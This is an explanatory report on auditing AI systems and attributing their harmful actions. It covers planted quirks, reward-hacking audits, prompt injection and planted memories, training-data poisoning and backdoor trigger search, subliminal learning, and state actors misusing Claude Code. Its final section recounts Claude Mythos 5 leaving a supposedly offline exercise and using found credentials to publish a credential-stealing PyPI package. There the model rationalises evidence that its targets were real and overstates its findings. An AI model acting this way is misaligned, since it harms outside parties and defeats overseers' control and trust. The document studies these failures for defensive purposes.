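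The clearest effects were on reward hacking, which here meant finding unintended workarounds for impossible coding tasks. When Grok 4.5 audited another copy of itself with no extra material, the average score was 4.8. The score fell to 1.3 when the auditor had a real codebase to draw on, and rose to 9.1 when it instead had transcripts of the target attempting a related benchmark. The target was the same model throughout, yet a reader would think it a moderate cheat from the first result, honest from the second, and a cheat at almost every opportunity from the third.

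The transcripts seem to have contributed little. The researchers had included the benchmark's abstract to explain them, and the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The auditor probably got ideas from it for scenarios that provoke cheating. When the researchers described reward hacking in different terms, the increase from the transcripts disappeared. Neither the transcripts nor the abstract consistently affected the other two behaviours, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user who insisted on a bad code change.

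Slater and colleagues can't say why the codebase lowered the score. The target may have behaved better because the task seemed more realistic, in which case the lower score is closer to the truth. The codebase may instead have made the auditor less inventive, which would make the lower score misleading.

An investigator who asks an AI agent to audit the storage agent will have to tell the auditor something about the missing backups. The experiments suggest running the audit with several auditor models and several descriptions of the incident, and distrusting any finding that appears with only one model or only one description.

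### How the training method changes the result

AuditBench suggested that how easy a flaw is to find depends on how the researchers planted it. But its models also differed in how strongly they showed their behaviours, and stronger behaviours are easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks in models with about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They removed most of the difference in strength by adjusting the training so that nearly all versions of a quirk appeared about equally often, within six percentage points of a reference version.

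They used seven training recipes, most of which added the quirk to a finished model, as AuditBench did. The most realistic recipe changed a stage of the model's original training called direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. The researchers rewrote or replaced some of those pairs, or added new ones, so that the quirk was part of the ordinary training data. They made another set of models by distillation, training a fresh model of a different design on a quirky model's answers.

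Their main test used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An investigator using the oracles on activations from text unrelated to the quirk identified it in 41.1% of cases for directly trained models and 16.3% for distilled ones. The rate for distilled models fell to 5.6% when the quirky teacher had learned by DPO. Models trained with the realistic recipe were also among the hardest to read in nearly every comparison. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake quirk, so chance probably doesn't explain the gaps between recipes.

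The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy made before the quirk was added. Developers of a leading model often have no such copy. The storage agent's developer could compare the agent with an earlier version, but the two would differ in many ways besides how they treat backups.

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines how planting a flaw in a model can damage the rest of it. The researchers compared 80 published models, trained to follow a secret rule in decisions such as whether to buy a car, with the original model. The trained models' scores were 85.7% of the original's for general conversation, but only 46.7% for how natural their reasoning looked. All 11 earlier studies the paper lists had measured the planted behaviour, but none had fully measured conversational ability.

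This damage affects what the tools find. Wang and colleagues tested the logit lens, a simpler relative of the J-lens that converts activations into likely words, on 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The lens revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A tool can therefore do worse on a damaged model organism than on a healthy one with the same quirk.

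Their advice is to train with DPO rather than by imitation, to avoid adding ordinary conversations to the training data without checking the effect, and to move the finished model part of the way back towards the original. If W₀ stands for the original weights and W₁ for the weights after planting, the merged weights are

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

With q = 0.7, each weight keeps 70% of the change from training. A lower q restores more of the model's normal abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so researchers need a value at which the behaviour still appears reliably.

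Planting can also introduce a flaw that nobody intended. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some AuditBench models kept writing after their answer and invented the user's reply. They traced this to a mistake in the KTO training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. Otherwise, an auditor could have reported a real flaw and been marked wrong because it was not the planted one.

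### From planted flaws to ordinary ones

Planted flaws are useful because they are the only kind that lets researchers count what an auditor missed. They also aren't wholly artificial, since researchers plant them with many of the same techniques that developers use to shape ordinary models, including imitation and preference training. And if a tool can't find a simple quirk that researchers planted, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtle one.

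A common objection to these tests is that narrow training leaves unusually clear traces. Szablewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which Minder and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations of a narrowly trained model and those of the original. Amplifying that average difference was often enough to make the model reveal its quirk. A flaw that developed gradually during months of varied training might leave no such trace.

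Minder and colleagues found that adding even a little unrelated material to the training data made the traces harder to read. Szablewski and colleagues added equal amounts of related and unrelated data, and in eight comparisons using activation oracles, the success rate fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and hardly changed in four. Narrowness is therefore probably not the whole explanation. The results for distilled models and for the more realistic recipe are better evidence for the objection, although they come from very small models with harmless quirks.

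The CHIVE experiments tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. The three tools that failed to improve predictions there had all helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues also used another model to improve each tool's prompts and settings overnight, but this made no difference. However, their predictors had to say whether editing a prompt would change a known behaviour, whereas players of an auditing game have to discover an unknown one. The tools may have failed because the flaws were natural, because the task was different, or for both reasons.

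Some auditing methods also find problems that nobody planted. Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models and reported deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse. Anthropic's auditing agents also contributed to the published assessment of Claude 4. These results don't show how often the methods succeed, because nobody knows how many problems they missed.

It would be convenient to treat success on planted flaws as an upper limit on success with natural ones. Wang and colleagues' results count against this, since damage from planting can hide a flaw as well as expose it. The uncertainty has practical consequences. If an investigator initially thinks there is a probability π that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit would find such an objective with probability s, the probability after a clean audit is

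π(1 − s) / ( π(1 − s) + 1 − π )

This assumes that the audit never flags a harmless model. If the initial suspicion is 10% and s is 86.6%, the rate for the best AuditBench tool on its easiest group of models, a clean result lowers the suspicion to 1.5%. If s is 22.2%, the average for the hardest group, the suspicion falls only to 8%. The investigator can't know which figure is closer to the truth without knowing how the objective got into the model.

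The storage agent's developer could reduce this uncertainty by training several copies of the same model to delete backups for different reasons, such as a shortcut for freeing space or an aversion to people undoing the agent's changes. It could use more than one training recipe for each reason. Each copy should delete the backups when given Friday's transcript. If a tool can't distinguish the copies by reason, its reading of the original agent is not a good basis for choosing between those reasons. If it can distinguish them under every recipe, its reading of the original deserves more weight, though it might still be detecting traces of the extra training, which the original agent never had.

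## Telling a system's own objectives from outside interference

If the developer of the storage agent found a hidden objective, it would have to retrain the model. If the maintenance notes contained a planted sentence instead, retraining would be expensive and would leave the sentence in place for the next agent to read. If the developer blamed the notes when the model did have a hidden objective, it would put the agent back to work with that objective intact.

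Outside interference is a cause of an agent's behaviour introduced by someone other than the developer or an authorised operator. That person can plant text for the agent to read, change its prompt, tamper with its training data, weights or software, or use the agent for their own ends.

| Route | Where to look for a trace | Test that separates it from the model's own disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Injected text | Tool results in the transcript | Remove the instruction, keep the facts and rerun |
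| Planted memory, or a message from another agent | The memory store or message channel | Delete the entry and rerun |
| Altered system prompt | The prompt and its change history | Restore the approved prompt and rerun |
| Poisoned training data | The training documents | Compare the model with a version trained without them |
| Backdoor | A trigger in the transcript | Change the trigger slightly and rerun |
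| Substituted weights or software | File hashes and the server's own records | Recompute the run with the expected weights |
| A person with their own purposes | Requests and account records | Give the model the same tools without that person's instructions |

### Planted text and planted memories

Indirect prompt injection works because a model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and may treat a sentence in the page as an instruction. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) cites a Nikkei investigation which found that researchers from 14 universities had hidden instructions in their papers, sometimes in white or tiny type, to get favourable reviews from language models. An investigator who opened such a paper on a screen might not see the instructions, and would need the text as the model received it.

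Many agents also keep notes between sessions and look up the relevant ones later. Someone who plants a false note can influence a run in which no suspicious web page or email appears. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) tests three published methods for attributing failures on 64 harmful actions, all caused by a planted note. One method, which uses the log to work out what would have prevented the failure, attributed all 64 actions to the model. Another was right half the time, compared with 53.5% for ordinary failures.

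The logs in these cases contained a forbidden output, no safety alarms and a memory that looked like legitimate company policy, so a faulty model seemed the best explanation. In one example, four safety classifiers passed the output because they inspected only the final message. The agent's reasoning cited the planted rule as its authority for including an account number, so anyone who read that reasoning would have had a good lead.

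Questioning the agent may not reveal the memory that influenced it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can give a fluent explanation that omits the memory, document or tool result behind its action, so the user may mistake the behaviour for a general tendency of the model. A better test is to delete the suspected memory entry and rerun the episode. Since memory stores change, the company needs a copy from the time of the incident for this test.

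Messages from other agents can have the same effect. Wijk and colleagues found that in the attack on Hugging Face, some agents acted as recruiters and pressed others to run experiments that put their own tasks at risk.

### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory. Gizmodo quotes xAI's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI said that the person responsible had bypassed the company's review process for prompt changes.

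The behaviour fits this account because it began suddenly, concerned one topic whatever users asked, and stopped within about a day, after xAI reversed the change. A disposition in the weights would not normally come and go like that unless xAI had also switched to a different version of the model. Comparing the two prompts on the same weights would rule out a model switch as the cause.

Grok gave conflicting explanations. SpaceDaily reports that Grok told one user it was "instructed by my creators at xAI" to raise the subject. It later told CNBC that it was not programmed to do so, according to eWeek. Both answers could reflect the prompt Grok had at the time, if xAI had removed the instruction before the second answer. But Grok could not have determined from the prompt whether its creators had approved the instruction, because a prompt contains the text of an instruction but may not reliably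 show who wrote it.

Reruns can't settle that question either, because an authorised employee could have typed the same sentence and produced the same behaviour. An investigator needs the change history and the access records. The public has only xAI's account, and the company did not name the person responsible. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, and that it has since published Grok's prompts on GitHub. Outsiders can now look for further changes, provided the published prompts are the ones in use.

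### Attributing an action to part of the context

When a transcript contains dozens of documents, an investigator needs a way to find the ones that influenced the action. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove one part at a time and measure how the probability of the action changes. If C is the full context, X is one part of it and Y is the action, the influence of X is

Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

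Suppose the storage agent gives its delete command a probability of 0.4. Without the maintenance notes, the probability falls to 0.004, so the notes' influence is ln(0.4/0.004) ≈ 4.6. Without the administrator's request, it falls only to 0.3, so the request's influence is ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in successful injections and call it a dominance shift. In ordinary runs, the user's request had the most influence on consequential actions.

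These probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so Kim and colleagues calculate them with a smaller open model. They cite earlier work in which such scores correlated at 0.94 between models that differed tenfold in size. Their system rewrites any passage that has more influence than the user's request, then lets the agent choose again. In a customer-service test where the attacker could adapt to the conversation, this reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. These figures reflect both the attribution and the rewriting, so they don't show how often the system identified the right passage.

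The researchers also found that after an agent reads planted text, its reasoning may repeat the planted idea, so removing the original text leaves a copy behind. Attacks succeeded in 1.75% of cases on average when they cleaned the text but kept the later reasoning, and in 0.29% when they blanked that reasoning too. An investigator who removes a suspect page and reruns the episode should therefore restart the agent from a point before it first reacted to that page.

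Rerunning the model with one part of its context removed at a time can miss overlapping causes, and an attacker can exploit this by spreading an instruction over several documents. Wang and colleagues' AttnTrace tool instead uses attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. It averages the highest weights in each passage and repeats the calculation on random subsets of the context, so that competing passages appear together less often. On one set of questions, 95% of the passages it identified were malicious, and it found 95% of the malicious passages. Both figures were 80% for the best earlier method.

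A model can attend to a passage without acting on it, so the investigator has to remove the passage and rerun the model. For this reason, *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes a tool that reports two stretches of text. One shows where the context supported the output, and the other is the smallest stretch whose removal disrupts the behaviour.

Researchers can also use probes to look for injections in an agent's activations. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that these probes score 0.93 to 0.98 in standard tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But those tests compare the moment an agent reads planted text with other moments in the same runs, which also differ in timing and in how much the agent has just read. A probe that had learned to detect long tool results could score well and then raise false alarms on long harmless pages.

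### What removing a web page proves

Suppose the storage agent had opened a web page of backup advice on Friday, and that it deleted the backups in most reruns that included the page. An investigator then removes the page, restarts the agent five times, and sees one deletion.

If the page injected an instruction, deletions should be rare without it. Let this explanation predict a rate of 10%. If the agent's own disposition was responsible and the page was incidental, deletions should remain common, say 60%. The probabilities of exactly one deletion in five are

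- injection: 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.328
- disposition: 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.077

The likelihood ratio is 0.328/0.077, or about 4.3 to 1 in favour of injection. An investigator who started at even odds should now put the probability of injection at 81%, and one who started at 10% should raise it to only 32%. Four deletions in 20 reruns would be the same proportion but much stronger evidence, about 330 to 1.

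The ratio depends heavily on the predicted rates. If the predicted rate under disposition were 30% instead of 60%, one deletion in five would very slightly favour disposition. The investigator should therefore set the rates before the rerun, using similar episodes without a suspect page.

Even a ratio of 330 to 1 would show only that the page mattered. The page might have ordered the agent to delete old backups. Or it might have contained a harmless explanation of how to unlock protected backups, which gave an agent that already tended to delete backups the means to do it. Both explanations predict few deletions without the page, so repeating this rerun can't distinguish them.

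### An order or an opportunity

To separate the two explanations, the investigator keeps the page's facts, removes its orders and reruns the agent. If an order caused the deletions, the deletion rate should stay near 10%. If the agent was taking an opportunity, the rate should return to about 60%. At those rates, deletions in four of five runs would be 576 times as likely if the agent had been taking an opportunity as if it had been following an order. No deletions in five runs would be about 58 times as likely if it had been following an order.

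*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) automates this test as a defence. Whenever an agent proposes a tool call, the system queries the same model again with a softened version of everything the agent has read. Another model writes this version, turning code-like structures into prose and commands into reports, so that "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". A stronger setting also weakens any reasons the text gives for acting. If the second query doesn't produce an equivalent call, the system blocks the original one.

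The second query keeps the agent's past actions unchanged. If the agent instead ran freely on the softened text, small differences in planning would build up, and the two runs might diverge for reasons unrelated to any injection.

On a standard benchmark, the defence stopped every attack in four fixed styles on all four models tested. With only the lightest softening, 12.2% of attacks in one style succeeded. A further test simulated attackers who knew how the defence worked and could make 200 attempts per case. They succeeded in four of 61 cases (6.6%) on Gemini 2.5 Flash and six of 61 (9.8%) on Llama 3.3 70B. On long travel-booking tasks, Llama's choices varied so much between queries that the defence also blocked legitimate calls, and the completion rate fell by roughly 20%.

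He and colleagues left out cases in which the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as the tasks on a to-do list. An instruction in such a document is arguably the user's own. The storage case comes close to this, because the administrator asked the agent to clear out whatever the company no longer needed. If the notes were the company's usual list of unneeded files, following them was part of the agent's task, and the investigator would have to find out who added the backups to the list.

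*MELON* (2025) describes a defence based on the reverse rerun, which keeps the content the agent has read but replaces the user's request with a neutral task. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the content probably prompted it. This test can miss an injection when the agent obeys it at a different step in the two runs, and it can raise a false alarm when the agent happens to make a matching call. The defence stopped nearly all fixed attacks on Gemini in He and colleagues' comparison, but adaptive attackers beat it in 82% of cases.

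| Rerun | If the page gave an order | If the page offered an opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Page removed | Few deletions | Few deletions |
| Facts kept, orders softened | Few deletions | Many deletions |
| Page kept, request replaced with a neutral task | Many deletions | Many only if the agent needs no request to act |

### Poisoned data and backdoors

Removing a page does not help if someone planted the behaviour during training. Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where an attacker can publish documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how many documents it takes to plant a behaviour. They worked mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

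Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, and a successfully poisoned model wrote gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

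Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their percentage of the training data. They got the same result for backdoors that made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. However, producing gibberish is much simpler than sabotaging a server only under certain conditions, and the largest models in the study were small by current standards. Further training on clean data also gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor.

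Poisoned documents are hard to find by reading the training data. They averaged 1,680 tokens each. If the clean documents were about the same length, the training set for the largest models would have contained roughly 155 million documents. An auditor who read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 15% chance of seeing at least one poisoned document.

In the experiments on language and on harmful requests, the models usually acted normally when given a phrase that looked similar to the trigger. This makes the trigger very hard to find by blind search, because a near miss usually gives no sign of being close. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and checking all of them at a million a second would take about 32 years.

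The search for a trigger is much easier after a known incident. If a backdoor caused the storage agent to delete the backups, the trigger was somewhere in its context on Friday. An investigator can replace half of the context with neutral text and rerun the agent, keep whichever half still produces the deletion, and repeat. Reducing 100,000 tokens to one takes 17 rounds, or 340 reruns at 20 per round. The search fails if the trigger has two separate pieces, or if the replaced half contains something the agent needs for the task.

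Suppose the search ends at the server's name, "vault-07". The investigator can change the name to "vault-08" and rerun the agent. If it no longer deletes the backups, that suggests a precise backdoor, because an ordinary tendency to delete backups should survive a meaningless change. Next, the investigator can include the original name in another model's context. A trigger should affect only models that have learned it, while an injected instruction means much the same to any capable model. The developer can then search the training data for the name, which is far quicker than reading documents at random.

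### Traits hidden in ordinary data

Searching the training data for suspicious words would not reveal every kind of influence. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a student model on the results, filtered to leave only numbers. The student sometimes came to prefer the same animal, though its training data never mentioned any animals.

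Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, investigated when this happens. LoRA is a cheap form of training that leaves the original weights W₀ fixed and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are thin matrices, the rank r sets how complex the addition can be, and α sets its size. In the models tested, the transferred preference was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained instead.

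The effect also depended on the system prompt. Before training, one version of Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt the researchers had used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

LoRA keeps its added weights separate from the original ones, so the researchers could switch the added weights on or off at individual tokens. For the cat and eagle preferences, switching them on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect. Switching them on everywhere except there removed nearly all of the effect.

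Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour. Their evidence is good for the small open models they tested. OpenAI has not published how its training service works, so the evidence is weaker for its GPT-4.1 models, in which Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect.

The experiments also show how to narrow down when a behaviour arose by comparing a model with an earlier version. If the developer had used LoRA, it could switch off the adapter and give the earlier model Friday's transcript. If the deletions stopped, the behaviour came from that round of training. If they continued, the cause would be older, perhaps in data the model saw at the start of its training. Without Friday's system prompt, the comparison could miss a change as large as the one in Qwen. Even with the prompt, it can't show whether an attacker or the developer's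 own training was responsible.

### Checking which weights and software ran

An intruder could also replace the finished weights without interfering with training. If the developer publishes a hash of the genuine weights, the company can compare it with the hash of the file it loaded. A match shows that the file is genuine, but not that the server used it on Friday evening.

The DiFR check described earlier tests the output itself, but an average over the whole transcript could miss a substitution. At a match rate of 98%, roughly what its researchers found, a transcript of 10,000 tokens would contain about 200 mismatches by chance, give or take 14. A substituted model might behave like the genuine one until the delete command, then write five tokens that the genuine model would not have sampled. That would bring the total to about 205, which would look normal. But the investigator would expect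 fewer than one mismatch in a command of 30 tokens, and if mismatches are independent, five or more would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 such commands. The check should therefore concentrate on the delete command.

A perfect match shows only that the expected weights produced the text. A backdoor that someone trained into those weights before the developer computed the hash would pass both checks. The software could also have run a different command from the one the model wrote, as happened in some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. To detect this, the company needs to compare the transcript with the storage server's own record of the commands it received.

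### People using the system for their own ends

Sometimes a harmful objective comes from the person giving the instructions, even though nobody has tampered with the software, weights or documents. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

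The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from scanning to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen credentials and decided which data to take.

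A company that examined only its own attacked systems could easily have mistaken this attack for an agent acting on its own, because most of the activity was automatic. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes the general problem that an affected party sees the harmful requests but cannot tell from its evidence which account or operator is behind them. The same is true when a well-meaning operator has misconfigured an agent or an injected instruction has redirected it.

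Anthropic could see the instructions and the pretext, and also sustained rates of several operations a second. The transcripts were essential for establishing whose objective the system was pursuing, because speed shows only that the activity was automated. Nian and colleagues recommend recording the whole chain of responsibility, from the user through the agent to the tool and the outside service.

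Anthropic's report doesn't include the corresponding test, which would give Claude the same tools without the operators' instructions to see whether it chose to attack anyone. But humans made decisions at each major stage, so the operators' objective is still by far the best explanation for the attacks. The report gives much less support for the claim of state sponsorship, because it doesn't explain how Anthropic identified the group.

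Although the purpose of the attack didn't come from Claude, the model's own tendencies also affected the campaign. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

### When both explanations are true

Interference during training can become the model's own objective. If an attacker had poisoned the storage agent's training so that it sought to destroy backups in any situation, there would be no planted sentence to remove. The earlier tests would correctly show that this objective was the agent's own.

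In that case, the objective is the agent's own, and an outsider also caused it. Reruns and internal measurements mainly help establish whether the objective is the agent's own, while training data and access records mainly help establish whether an outsider caused it. The developer needs the first answer to repair the model and the second to keep the attacker from doing the same thing to its successor. With a backdoor, the tendency is in the weights, but whoever knows the trigger can decide when it appears. Subliminal learning may involve no attacker, since a developer could accidentally pass on a trait by training one model on another's output.

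An injection's success can also depend on a disposition the model already has. In He and colleagues' tests without a defence, text telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to ignore its previous instructions succeeded in 1.5% of cases, while text imitating a message from the user succeeded in 33%. The imitated user message succeeded in 22% of cases on Llama 3.3 70B. Success depended on both the wording and how readily each model accepted the text as a real request.

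Suppose the storage agent deletes the backups in 70% of reruns when the notes contain a planted sentence and in 5% when they don't. The developer then retrains the agent to ask before it deletes any backup, and the rates fall to 4% with the sentence and 2% without it. Starting from the original 70%, removing the sentence lowers the rate by 65 percentage points, and replacing the agent with the retrained one lowers it by 66. These reductions add up to more than 70 points because most of the deletions needed both the sentence and the original agent, so it makes no sense to assign each a percentage of the blame.

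The company should remove the sentence and find out who planted it. But if it then puts the original agent back to work, the next person who can edit the notes will be able to make the agent delete the backups again.

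## One incident examined by four methods

An agent that does harm may have misunderstood its situation, or it may be inclined to carry on regardless of its situation. Anthropic had to consider both explanations in 2026, after Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The company first blamed a misunderstanding. Over the next six weeks, it read the model's reasoning, questioned the model, reran edited copies of the transcript and examined the model's activations. By September, it was also blaming the model's own tendencies.

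### How the package became public

Anthropic's partner Irregular had built the exercise, a capture-the-flag challenge in which an agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but didn't limit where the agent could look for the text. The internet connection was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

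By its 30th action, Mythos 5 had reached the real internet with credentials it found during the task. It had also read a document about a Python package that one of the fictional target's users occasionally installed. Nobody had registered that package on PyPI. The model decided to register the name, upload code that would steal credentials, and wait for the target to install it. This was not a prompt injection, because the document mentioned the package but did not instruct the model to do any of this. Anthropic isn't sure whether the designers intended this solution.

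The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it looked for a phone number to get an email address. It tried to use payment credentials and find cryptocurrency to buy a number, but failed. Eventually it found a disposable email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. Around action 1,400 it began publishing its package, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new uploads. One scanner leaked its credentials, which the model used to get into that company's live database. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour. The model was preparing another one when the session timed out at action 1,881.

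### The claim about belief

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) stated that Mythos 5 believed the package registry was part of the simulation. It described this incident and two others as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but criticised how far the model had gone.

There was a reasonable case for this. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, and security exercises often include realistic details. The model also repeatedly described the environment as simulated in its reasoning. At one point it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then dismissed this concern because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine, and because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

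On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had based those claims solely on what the model said it believed. The company now diagnosed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm.

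These diagnoses lead to different predictions. If biased reasoning were the whole problem, the model should stop once it accepts that its targets may well be real, whereas a reckless model would continue despite the risk.

### What the model wrote

Anthropic showed each tool output from the run, without its context, to a fresh instance of Mythos 5 and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The fresh instances judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original chain of thought, the model clearly interpreted incoming evidence as pointing to a real system only three times, in about 1% of actions. It treated the evidence as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and ignored the question in 27%.

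Anthropic calls the 1% a share of all actions, but three out of 1,881 would be 0.16%. The percentage implies a total of about 270, so it probably covers only some of the actions.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the original run. Anthropic asked the fresh instances directly, whereas the original model had to raise the question unprompted. This can't explain much of the gap, because even among the actions where the original model took a position, it recognised real evidence less than 2% of the time. More seriously, the fresh instances lacked the original context, including the statement that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to discount realistic details.

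It was not a good enough reason to discount realistic outputs indefinitely. Suppose the model had started at 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and that a simulated internet would produce an equally realistic output nine times out of ten. Each realistic output would then multiply the odds of a real internet by 1/0.9, and after 44 independent outputs the odds would be about even. But the outputs might not be independent, because a perfect replica of the internet would get every detail right. A model that takes this possibility seriously enough can explain away any amount of evidence.

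After finding a number of real domains, Mythos 5 called its surroundings "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" and took the security scanners for scripted actors. It never systematically tested whether the environment was simulated. In five places, when it saw signs that the internet was real, it noted in its reasoning that its next step would work whether or not it was. None of these steps was harmful in itself, so the remarks are only weak evidence that it was indifferent to harm.

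### What it said when questioned

Anthropic also paused copies of the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to uploading the package, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, although by then the model had seen far more evidence that the systems were real.

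The share jumped to about 40% after the scaffold compacted the context for the second time, near action 1,690. Compaction replaces earlier text with a summary and adds no new evidence about the outside world, so the jump suggests that the model's answers depended heavily on how its context described the situation.

The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its ordinary answers and in 27% when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that the operators wouldn't see. The model may have held back its concerns from the operators. But telling a model that its answer is private may also suggest that it has something to admit, so the private answers aren't necessarily more honest.

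When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model withdrew the admission and said its environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then called this a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

Two contradictory answers could both be sincere if the model works out its estimate afresh from the context each time. Anthropic's conclusion that at least one of them can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs is therefore a little too strong. Either way, an investigator couldn't rely on just one of the answers.

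### What changed in the reruns

In its resampling experiments, Anthropic restarted the model at action 58, when it was still exploring, and at action 67, just before it committed to the upload. Anthropic edited the preceding output to include signs of either a real or a simulated internet, such as certificate details, and then let the model continue for five turns.

At action 67, the model wrote in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and signs of a real internet raised that share to about 88%. The model still took actions outside its intended environment in about 45% of reruns, whether it saw real signs, fake signs or neither. In one rerun it wrote that the registry looked like the real one or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". A false belief that the target was simulated can't fully explain these actions, because they were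 about as common when the model doubted that belief more often.

Anthropic then added a line to the output stating that the host was live on the public internet, not an emulated service or a replica. With this line added, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of reruns, it instead looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

These two results are compatible if Mythos 5 was reckless in the ordinary sense, meaning it would accept a substantial risk of attacking real systems but wouldn't attack systems it was certain were real. However, the added line ruled out the model's usual excuse, which a real server's response wouldn't normally do, so the model may have treated the line more like an instruction than evidence.

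Explicit instructions worked, but their effect faded quickly. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When this message came last in the context, the model stopped immediately in 90% of replays. The rate fell to 55% after one turn of the model's own activity and 40% after three. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. Anthropic attributes this to the momentum it also saw in its replays of the UK institute's incident, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

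### What the activations suggested

Anthropic found 234 actions for which the model explicitly called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of these (19%), a natural language autoencoder (NLA) produced a description indicating that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no doubt about the simulation. For example, the model wrote that it was at the simulated checkout page of Stripe, a payment company, while the NLA's description referred to a real Stripe page.

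A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. Although the model had not written words such as "probably" and "perhaps", the lens detected them at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched text.

Anthropic says these results only weakly suggest that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts. NLA descriptions contain invented details, and the template lens gives single-word scores that are hard to interpret. The word "real" is also ambiguous, since "real Stripe Checkout page" may mean only that the page loaded and worked. Anthropic gives no comparable NLA figure for an exercise that was simulated. If the descriptions also mention something "real" in 19% of such cases, the 44 actions are not evidence of hidden doubts.

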